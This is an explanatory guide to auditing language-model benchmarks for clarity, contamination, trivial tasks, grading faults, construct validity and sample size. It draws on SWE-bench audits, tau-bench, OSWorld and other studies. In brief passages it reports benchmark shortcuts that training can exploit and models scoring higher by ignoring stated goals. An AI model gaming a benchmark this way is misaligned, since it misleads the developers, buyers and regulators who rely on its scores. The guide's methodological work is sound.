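# How to check a language-model evaluation before publishing it: task clarity, contamination, tools, grading and sample size

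## What a language-model evaluation consists of and how its score can go wrong

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. A language-model evaluation, or eval, measures how well a model does a particular task, such as answering chemistry questions or repairing software. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a grant-maker's call for better tests of AI capabilities, uses the word for the complete process, which includes the test conditions, the problems, the grading and the reporting of results. A benchmark, in contrast, is a fixed set of problems with a grading method, which lets different people give many models the same test. Usage varies, though. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation"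 for the set of problems alone.

### Who relies on the scores

Developers use evaluations to decide how to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the company's pre-release tests. Anthropic treated the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its evaluations by the level of dangerous capability they help assess, "High" or "Critical".

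Outside testers can also change what a company ships. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant of the model, tested without its separate biological filters, rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so the gap was in one layer of protection. A faulty benchmark might have missed the gap, or might have led OpenAI to spend the last weeks before launch fixing something that worked.

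Governments also need accurate scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to run its own tests, on data that models have not seen in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Open Philanthropy describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take some step, such as pausing training, once a model reaches a stated level of capability. Such a promise depends on a test that detects that level correctly. Buyers use scores in decisions about procurement and implementation, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* notes. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that researchers use benchmarks to judge which changes to a model count as improvements, so a bad benchmark can misdirect later work. Official bodies and academic groups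 have responded with checklists for evaluators.

### What happens when an evaluation runs

The simplest kind of evaluation is a question-and-answer test. A typical example is GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. Software called the harness sends each problem to the model, records the reply and gives it to a grader, which decides whether the answer passes. The grader can be an answer key, a program, another model or a person. GSM8K's grader checks whether the answer exactly matches the right number. The harness then averages the grades. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, 17.1% on a language model as grader and 13.0% on human ratings.

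A model can answer the same problem differently on different tries, so evaluators often run each problem several times. How they combine the results can greatly affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that succeeds on 75% of tries. Such an agent has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. A programmer who can throw away failed attempts may care about the 98% figure, while a company that puts the agent in front of customers needs the 42% figure.

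Agent tests have more parts. An agent is a model with a scaffold, the software that lets it act in steps and use tools. (Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the harness that runs the test.) The agent works in an environment, meaning the files, programs or websites that the problem concerns. It might open a file, run a command, read the error message and try something else, and the test harness records all of this in a transcript. The grader then usually inspects the final state of the environment, which can differ from what the agent reported in the transcript. In Anthropic's example, the agent says at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

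*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why agent tests are harder to get right than question-and-answer tests. First, the evaluator has to build and maintain a working environment and its tools, whereas a question-and-answer test needs only text. Second, the agent produces code, edited files or free text, and a list of right answers is seldom enough to grade these. The score also reflects the model and the scaffold together, so the same model can score differently with a different scaffold.

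In an invented example, an evaluator tests how well AI agents correct spreadsheets, using 50 problems. Each problem consists of a workbook with one planted error, such as a total that leaves out the last row, and a written request to correct it. The agent can open the workbook, change cells and save it. A program then compares the saved workbook with a list of the cells that should have changed and their correct values. For each problem, the evaluator also keeps a reference solution, a corrected workbook that shows that the problem can be solved and that the grader accepts a right answer. Model A, running in a simple scaffold, passes 30 of the 50 problems, so its score is 60%.

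The comparison program may pass a workbook that still contains the error (a false accept) or fail one that the agent corrected properly in an unexpected way (a false reject). The 60% score includes any such mistakes, and nobody can detect them from the score alone.

### Bias and noise

A score can be wrong because of noise or bias, which need different remedies. Noise is error from chance, and it shrinks as the evaluator adds problems. Bias pushes the score in one direction however many problems there are. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same distinction for measurements in general, between random errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item, and systematic errors, which depart consistently from the target.

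Model A passed thirty of these fifty workbooks that day, so the 60% is exact as a record of that run. Noise matters when someone uses the figure to predict performance on other workbooks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Chance affects scores through both the selection of problems and the model's own inconsistency, and the contribution of each differs between tests. NIST found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on any single table question than on any single fallacy question, but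 their results varied more from one table question to the next.

If the fifty workbooks are a random draw from a large stock and Model A tries each once, the typical size of the chance error in its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of problems passed and n is the number of problems. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, this is about 7 percentage points. With the same p and 5,000 problems, it would be about 0.7 percentage points.

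Suppose that Model A really corrects 70% of such workbooks, but the comparison program wrongly rejects enough good corrections to lower the average score to 60%. Evaluators commonly report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if chance were the only source of error. With fifty problems and a score of 60%, the interval runs from about 46% to 74%, which is wide enough to include the true 70%. With 5,000 problems, it narrows to 58.6% to 61.4% and excludes 70%, so the larger sample makes the evaluator more confident in a score that is still wrong.

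Several faults cause this sort of bias. An unclear request lowers the score if the agent fixes the error in a reasonable way that the evaluator did not have in mind. A trivial problem raises the score. For example, if the unedited workbook already matches the grader's list of cells, an agent that does nothing will pass. Contamination, the exposure of the model to the problems or their answers before or during the test, also raises the score. Broken tools mostly lower it, since an agent cannot correct a file that will not open. Even if crashes happen at random, they can only turn passes into failures, so their effect does not average out. Bad grading can raise or lower the score. Having too few problems makes the score noisy but does not bias it.

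Zhu and colleagues say an agent test must meet two conditions. The first, task validity, is that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, outcome validity, is that a pass from the grader means the task was completed. They examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found task-validity flaws in seven and outcome-validity flaws in seven, with relative errors of up to 100% in estimated performance. They chose the ten for popularity and range, so the proportions may not hold for agent benchmarks in general.

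Faults in a test can bias its score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs to the test and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%, so the faults account for only part of the 53-point increase. Adding more problems with the same grader and the same kind of descriptions would not have revealed the error.

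A faulty test biases comparisons between models unless the fault affects them all equally, and often it does not. Suppose the request does not specify where to save the corrected workbook, and the grading program opens only the original file. If model A saves a copy under a new name and model B overwrites the original, B will score higher even if both correct every error.

The line between bias and noise is less sharp when a language model does the grading. One grading model may be more lenient than another. Across all the graders that an evaluator might have picked, the difference is a matter of chance. But once the evaluator has picked one, its leniency affects every problem in the run and behaves like bias. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the uncertainty of an average score, which in simplified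 form is:

variance = (variation between problems)/N + (variation between prompt wordings)/V + (variation between graders)/M + mixed terms

Here N is the number of problems, V the number of prompt wordings and M the number of graders. Raising N does not reduce the third term. In Messing's analysis of 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice among three grading models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, the largest share. Going from one grader and one prompt to three of each was projected to cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often as the data grew. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly finds that, in comparisons between systems, adding problems is "futile" where particular graders favour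 particular systems, and only adding graders helps. Messing acknowledges that the method measures how far graders disagree, so three graders that share a mistake will look reliable.

### Construct validity

An evaluator could remove all these faults and still mislead people about what the score means. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that they could not verify directly. "Reasoning" and "safety" in language models are hard to measure for the same reason. Open Philanthropy's practical version is that models with high scores should perform well in the real world in the relevant domain, and models with low scores should perform poorly.

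Suppose the workbook evaluation has clear requests, working tools, a program that grades every file correctly and 5,000 problems that no model has seen. Its score would be accurate, but it would measure a different and easier skill than the "spreadsheet auditing" the evaluator reports. Every request told the agent that the workbook contained an error, and every workbook contained exactly one. An auditor mostly faces workbooks that nobody has flagged, many of them sound, and has to decide whether anything is wrong at all. An agent that always finds something to change could do well on the test but damage sound workbooks on the job.

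Published benchmarks show similar gaps. Bean and colleagues point to tests that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. The reviewers judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful when people read it as a test of logical reasoning. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because a single expert judged most of the papers, and agreement was moderate when two experts read the same 46 papers (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

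Construct validity depends on the claim as much as on the problems, so the evaluator can repair it by changing either. Adding workbooks without errors and requests that do not mention an error would bring the test closer to auditing. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the problems and narrow the claim, reporting that each workbook contained one error and that Model A, when told there was an error, corrected it in 60% of the workbooks. Narrowing the claim requires no further testing, but a buyer who wants an auditor will learn less from the result.

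## Clear tasks that state what the grader requires

A problem is clear if a competent person who sees only what the model sees could tell which results will pass. The model sees the environment as well as the written request, so a request can say to follow the layout of last month's report if that report is in the folder. If the layout appears only in the reference solution, the model has to guess it. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of software-repair problems, likewise counts a problem as underspecified if a solver could learn something necessary only from the reference solution or the tests. Anthropic's version of the standard is that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on whether a result passes.

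A clearly stated problem can still be very hard. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a problem written for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which an agent must install Windows XP in a virtual machine and leave it running at the login screen. The instructions are a few short paragraphs that give the names of the disk file and the administrator account, and the port for viewing the screen. The agent has to rebuild the installation disc so that no pop-up window interrupts the process, then wait 30 to 60 minutes for the installation to finish.

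Length is also a poor guide to clarity. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a good example of a task that consists of little more than three lines of code and the error message they produce. The test checks that the same code now gives the right answer. Long instructions can contradict the grader on a detail. Bercovich prefers short ones because every extra word may add an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests don't check. On this view, the instructions must be complete enough that anyone who meets them will pass, but they don't need to explain how the tests work.

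A small mismatch between a task's instructions and its grader can reverse the ranking of models. METR, a group that evaluates AI agents, found that several tasks in one of its benchmarks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

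### SWE-bench and its first repair

Much of the evidence on unclear problems comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that draws on 12 open-source Python projects. When a user reports a fault by writing an "issue", a programmer may respond with a "pull request", a set of code changes that often includes new tests. SWE-bench gives an agent the issue and the code from before the change. The harness then runs the pull request's tests, which the agent never sees, along with older tests that check that everything else still works. The programmer wrote the new tests for one particular solution, so they may fail a different solution that is just as good.

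In one problem from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user points out that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" To pass, the agent must make the function warn that the setting is deprecated, using exact wording that includes two version numbers. The project's developers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read.

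In 2024 OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 problems and rated both the description and the tests from 0 (no fault) to 3 (severe). OpenAI dropped a problem if any reviewer gave a 2 or a 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for descriptions that left too much out and 61.1% for tests that might fail a valid solution. OpenAI removed 68.3% for these or other faults, then chose 500 of the rest and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

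With its best scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of that rise could have come from removing hard problems along with unfair ones, so OpenAI also compared scores on problems with similar estimated repair times. Scores rose within these groups too, most clearly among the quicker repairs. This suggests that the developers had removed problems that hardly any agent could pass, whatever its ability.

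### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures. The company took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged.

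They found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these (35.5% of the 138), the tests were too narrow because they required an implementation detail that the description did not mention. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide because they checked for functions that the description did not specify. The other seven had assorted faults.

A problem from pylint, a Python code checker, had a narrow test. In the issue, a user wants pyreverse, a pylint tool that draws diagrams of code, to reflect type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer's solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. An agent that produces the right diagram but calls its function something else fails with an import error before any test of the diagram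 can run.

A problem from sympy, a mathematics library, had tests that covered faults missing from its description. The function `nthroot_mod` finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The description was an issue reporting that the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed this fault and two others that users had reported in separate issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often corrected the fault in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

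Each of the 82 faulty problems had passed review by three people in 2024, any of whom could have removed it. The later audit used more reviewers and started from problems that a strong model repeatedly failed.

The 59.4% comes from a sample of failures, which will contain a higher share of unfair tests than the full benchmark because unfair tests cause some failures. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, but the full share could be higher because the engineers did not review the other 362. Most of those probably accept correct solutions, since o3 passed them consistently. However, OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the original fixes, so a model could pass an unfair test by supplying a name that the description left out. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

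### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the company's own account, Scale AI kept vague issues and had experts write a list of requirements for each, sometimes with a description of the interface (the names and inputs that other code relies on). The company intended this text to give a solver enough context to reproduce the original fix without dictating how. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) says such additions can reduce ambiguity but also change the task. An agent given an expert's list has less to figure out than one given only a user's complaint, so evaluators should report where the requirements came from and when they were written.

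In July 2026, five months after the recommendation was made, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted it, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems were broken. An automated filter had first examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 problems. AI agents then investigated these with access to each project's code, which helped them distinguish questions the solver could answer from nearby code from those it had no way to answer. A researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 problems broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 problems, forming their own opinions before using the filter's analysis, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

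The 30% is therefore a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. It may still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had let through.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- Overly strict tests insist on unstated details of the implementation. OpenAI had earlier called these narrow tests.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a solver could not reasonably infer. OpenAI had earlier called these wide tests.
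- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete work can pass.

Low coverage is a fault in grading, and it accounted for 9.4% of the benchmark in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agents'. That leaves roughly a quarter of the benchmark where the main fault is a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. An evaluator can fix such a mismatch by changing either the tests or the instructions, as the change of name from "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts" suggests. In the sympy problem, the evaluator could delete the tests for the two extra faults or add those faults to the description.

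One task asks the agent to turn table-of-contents entries into lines of text. It comes from the OpenLibrary project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The request specifies the output character by character, with one space before the first divider. The hidden tests require two spaces, so an agent that follows the request exactly will fail.

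As of October 2026, Scale Labs' page for the benchmark had no reply to the audit. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a revised version of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose makers collected 119 publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. In 75 cases the reason was a narrow test, such as one that enforced particular wording or order.

Outsiders cannot easily check the audits. OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings of every problem in 2024, but Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the company published no labels for individual problems after either 2026 audit. Without them, nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the fair problems alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to disclose the hidden requirements its tests assume.

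Newer benchmarks also leave requirements unstated. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of several coding benchmarks, treats a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt does not state it and most of the models that pass the problem skip it. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 problems (25.7%) have underspecified prompts. The grades on these problems are not necessarily wrong, because an underspecified prompt lowers a score only if the grader enforces one interpretation. In two of the problems that the audit examined closely, every attempt it checked had passed the official tests. An evaluator who later makes the tests stricter could unfairly fail solutions for missing a requirement that the prompt does not state.

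### How to test a problem for clarity

The most direct test is to have a second person solve the problem blind. METR's *Quality Assurance*, a guide for people who write problems for the group, requires a solver other than the author, with reasonable skill in the field and no special information beyond the prompt. The setup should be as close as possible to the agent's, with the same files, software and restrictions. For very long problems, METR accepts a quicker version in which the solver reads the instructions, explores the files, notes anything confusing or missing and describes a plan. The author can then give hints to speed up the rest.

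A solver who hadn't seen the reference solution would probably have exposed the pylint fault by choosing a different function name and failing. Someone who reads the issue alongside the reference solution already knows the name and may not notice that the issue omits it.

A problem can be unclear even if one person solves it, since that person may have guessed the intended meaning. Two researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, disagreed about the wording of a task when they reviewed OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 everyday computer tasks. The request begins "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right". One researcher could not tell whether to move the box or the text inside it, while the other thought that "align" more clearly meant the text. They also found that people who knew the conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to call a request hopelessly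 ambiguous. It is therefore safer to use two solvers who have the knowledge that the evaluator expects of the agent.

The evaluator can also trace each requirement. This means listing everything the grader checks and finding, for each item, the sentence or file that tells the agent about it. In the workbook evaluation, suppose that the person who made the reference solutions sometimes typed "Revised" in cell A1 out of habit. The grading program's list of expected changes then includes that cell:

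| What the grader checks | Where the agent can learn of it |
|---|---|
| The March total has the correct value | "Correct the March total" |
| The other figures are unchanged | "Leave the other figures as they are" |
| Cell A1 contains the word "Revised" | Nowhere |

The same exercise would have exposed an OSWorld task that Epoch AI describes. The task is to find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires the pick-up and drop-off times to be 12 PM. In a Terminal-Bench task that Anthropic describes, the agent must write a script, but the instructions don't say where to save it and the tests check only one location. Bercovich recommends reading the reference solution for the same kind of hidden knowledge. If it goes straight to the fix without any step that would reveal the problem, the author may have relied on information that the agent cannot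 get.

The third method is to read the transcripts of failed attempts. Bercovich suggests running an agent five times and checking what the failures have in common to decide whether the problem is hard or unfair. Some failures are the agent's own fault. GPT-5, for example, tended to open files in an interactive text editor that it then could not operate. If several agents produce the same sensible result and the grader rejects it each time, the instructions or the grader are more likely to be the cause. When a leading model scores 0% over many tries, Anthropic treats this as a sign that the task is probably broken. Failed transcripts will not reveal an unclear problem that the agent passed by luck or from memory, so this method cannot replace the other two.

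Suppose these checks find the "Revised" requirement in 6 of the 50 workbook problems, and no agent would think to type the word. The highest possible score is then 44 out of 50, or 88%. Model A's 30 passes are 60% of all the problems but 68% of the 44 fair ones. Someone who reviewed only A's 20 failures would find that 6 of them, or 30%, were faulty problems, although only 12% of the whole set is faulty. The evaluator should decide which problems are unfair by comparing the instructions with the grader, and apply the decision to every model. Dropping problems just because A failed them would raise A's score whether or not they were unfair.

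### When real requests are ambiguous

Some evaluators object that making tasks this clear makes the test unrealistic. Scale Labs argues that benchmarks that discard vague issues do not reflect a real developer's work. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports that models are still bad at inferring what the user wants and respecting unstated constraints. Epoch AI grants that people give assistants vague requests and want a reasonable guess. One of its reviewers recalled a manager who gave vague instructions about formatting and was then upset with the result.

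Interpreting a request is a useful skill, but it causes problems when a score mixes it with another skill. Epoch AI found that interpreting the request often seemed by far the hardest part of an OSWorld task, so an agent could handle the software well and still fail. It is unclear how many tasks this affects. Human testers had completed 72% of the tasks in an earlier version, from which Epoch AI infers that ambiguity affects at most 28%. But testers may have guessed the meaning of some ambiguous tasks correctly, so 28% is an upper limit only on the share they failed because of ambiguity.

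In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used OSWorld's grading scripts to rewrite its task instructions to state what the grader required, while avoiding details that would make the tasks trivial. GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1% and Kimi 2.5's from 50.8% to 55.5%. Claude's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 5.0. Some of the improvement may have come from helpful detail in the new wording, but treating the original gap as a difference in computer skills would still have overestimated that difference.

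An evaluator who wants to test ambiguity can keep the vague request and change the grader, for example to accept every reasonable reading. For the slides, the grader would then pass an agent that moved the box as well as one that moved the text.

Another approach is to let the agent find out what the user meant. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested part of this with a language model playing the user. After a failed attempt, the simulated user explained how the agent's work differed from what the user wanted, and the agent could retry up to five times. GPT-5 scored 73.0% with these explanations, compared with 64.5% when it was told only that it had failed. Kimi 2.5 scored 72.7% compared with 62.3%, and Claude 77.4% compared with 73.2%. The explanations drew on the grader's results and were given without the agent asking, so the experiment shows that agents can use a clarification but not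 that they ask for one when they need it. To test that, an evaluation would have to let the agent ask questions before acting. It would also have to include some requests that are already clear, so that an agent that always asked would not get full marks.

A requirement can also be fair without being written down if any competent person would know it. Suppose the workbook grader accepts a corrected total only as a formula, but the request does not mention formulas. An accountant might consider this obvious, because a typed number will be wrong as soon as somebody changes a row. The evaluator can test this by giving the problem to several accountants who have not seen the grader. If they all enter a formula, the check is reasonable. If some type the number, the evaluator should either mention formulas in the request or accept either form.

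## Tasks that can be solved but not by guessing or doing nothing

A problem is nontrivial if someone with the relevant ability can solve it and someone without that ability cannot pass it. Zhu and colleagues combine these conditions in their definition of task validity, which requires that a task can be solved if and only if the solver has the ability being tested.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose one workbook has a password that appears nowhere in the request or the files. No agent will pass by luck, but even the best accountant will fail. In another workbook, the evaluator forgot to plant the error, so any accountant can pass, but so can an agent that never opens the file. A set with both faults can still produce a plausible average, because the first lowers scores and the second raises them.

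Some tasks can meet the second condition only partly, because a guess is sometimes right. Someone who knows nothing will answer a four-option question correctly a quarter of the time, so an evaluator can require only that such a person do no better than chance. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, with probability g of being right, it scores k + (1 − k)g on average. A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test therefore scores about 70%.

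### The agent that did nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. The agent has a company's policy and database, and talks with a simulated customer. Afterwards the harness compares the database with the one that a correct agent would have left and, on some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies. Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees that it is non-refundable and declines, which leaves the database as it was.

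An agent that stops immediately also leaves the database as it was. When Zhu and colleagues tested such an agent as part of their work on a checklist for agent benchmarks, it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. (Zhu, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the slides for a talk on the same work, gives the 35% to another model, o3-mini-high.)

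This doesn't show that GPT-4o is worse at customer service than an agent that does nothing. GPT-4o could pass tasks that required a change to the database, all of which the do-nothing agent failed. It could also fail tasks by giving in to a request for a forbidden refund. The average score doesn't show how often each of these happened. Requiring an agent to pass a task several times in a row doesn't help either, because it lowers an inconsistent agent's score and leaves the do-nothing agent's at 38%.

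Forbidden requests still belong in the test, because real customers make them. To keep an agent from passing by doing nothing, the evaluator could check that it looked up the ticket and explained the refusal. The evaluator could also pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the policy allows, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly.

The workbook evaluation runs into the same difficulty if the evaluator makes it more like real auditing. Suppose 8 of the 50 workbooks now contain no error, and the request says to correct the total only if it is wrong. An agent that does nothing scores 16%. Two invented models show what else the average can hide:

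| Agent | Passes among 42 workbooks with an error | Passes among 8 sound workbooks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 8 | 16% |
| Model A | 24 | 6 | 60% |
| Model B | 30 | 0 | 60% |

Model B repairs more errors than Model A but damages every sound workbook. A buyer needs the pass rates on both faulty and sound workbooks, along with the score for leaving every workbook unchanged.

Running a do-nothing agent takes almost no effort, yet Zhu and colleagues found no results from one in the reports for MLE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld or KernelBench. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) describes an automatic check that, for every family of tasks, a reference solution using only the agent's own tools earns full marks and an agent that calls "finish" immediately does not count as having completed the task.

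Near misses test a grader more thoroughly than an empty attempt does, because a grader that rejects an empty attempt may still accept a near miss. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the graders of several benchmarks on damaged versions of good work, such as a correct software fix with one of its added lines removed, or a customer-service run without its last change to the database.

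### Right answers without the question

For multiple-choice tests, a useful baseline is a model that sees the options but not the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone and tested it on held-out questions.

| Benchmark | Chance | Score from the options alone |
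|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |

MMMU-Pro is meant to test image understanding, but the model saw neither the image nor the question. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with ten options instead of four. A language model wrote the extra wrong options. Chandak and colleagues think this practice makes shortcuts, such as answering from the options alone, more common.

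The scores show how much a model could get from the options alone, which may be more than ordinary models get. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can read the question may also work out the answer instead of using the shortcut.

A model's high score without seeing the question can reflect real ability. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, give the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might reason that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer the inferred question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) likewise argues that accuracy from the options alone is not enough to call a benchmark flawed.

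Balepur and colleagues had three leading models answer problems from the options alone and guess the missing question. They flagged a problem only if the models chose the right option but guessed a different question. This method flagged 21% of the problems in one benchmark. That figure is approximate because the best automatic judge of whether the questions matched agreed with human reviewers 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed 64% of the time.

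The blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a shortcut can do harm even if current models don't use it, because developers will optimise for any benchmark that becomes popular, and training tends to find the easiest way to a higher score. The post gives the example of PostTrainBench, which measures progress towards automated AI research by giving an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model. The leading agents raise the score mostly by training the small model on reasoning written by stronger models, but this method could not improve a model that is already the strongest. To find such shortcuts before release, shash42 suggests training a small model on similar problems, or giving the benchmark to a coding agent and asking it to find exploits.

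### Human baselines

Evaluators can check both conditions by having people attempt the problems. Experts can show that a problem is solvable, and novices with the same time and tools can show whether it takes expertise. Open Philanthropy is often interested in both groups and wants them to have adequate tools, incentives, time and training. For the workbooks, the experts would be accountants, and the novices might be office workers who use spreadsheets but have never audited one. If no accountant can solve a problem, the evaluator should look for a fault in it. If most of the office workers can solve a problem, passing it is weak evidence of auditing skill.

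The conditions under which people are tested can reverse a comparison between people and models. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks. Participants who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people limited to 80 milliseconds, but only 6 beat those with unlimited time. Few published human baselines give enough detail to judge whether the conditions affected the comparison. Of 101 reports that introduced such benchmarks, 52 had no human baseline and only one stated a time limit.

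The right conditions for a human baseline depend on its purpose. The published human score on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to people with unlimited time, who scored only 60.6%, perhaps because they could not enlarge the images. The published score was meant to show that people could answer the questions, and generous conditions suit that purpose. A claim that a model beats people requires testing both under the same conditions, including the same questions, answer options and access to detail.

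Motivation also matters, though perhaps less. In a pilot for *ChatBench* (2025), people answered mathematics questions alone or with an AI's help. Average accuracy was higher when they received a small payment for correct answers in 19 of 27 comparisons, but the gains were slight. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that a poorly motivated human group can make a model look more dangerous than it is. It requires reports with a human baseline to state at least how much time people had and what resources they could use.

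### How much a problem can tell

A problem that meets both conditions may still be useless for comparing a particular set of models. Suppose a share p of the models pass it. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average grade is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If a share p of the models pass a problem, the variance of their pass/fail scores on it is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when half of them pass. If an evaluator picks two of the models independently at random, the chance that one passes and the other fails is twice the variance, or 2p(1 − p). That chance is 50% when p is 0.5 and 9.5% when p is 0.95. When all the models pass or all of them fail, the variance and this chance are both zero. The problem then adds the same amount to every model's total, so it cannot change their order.

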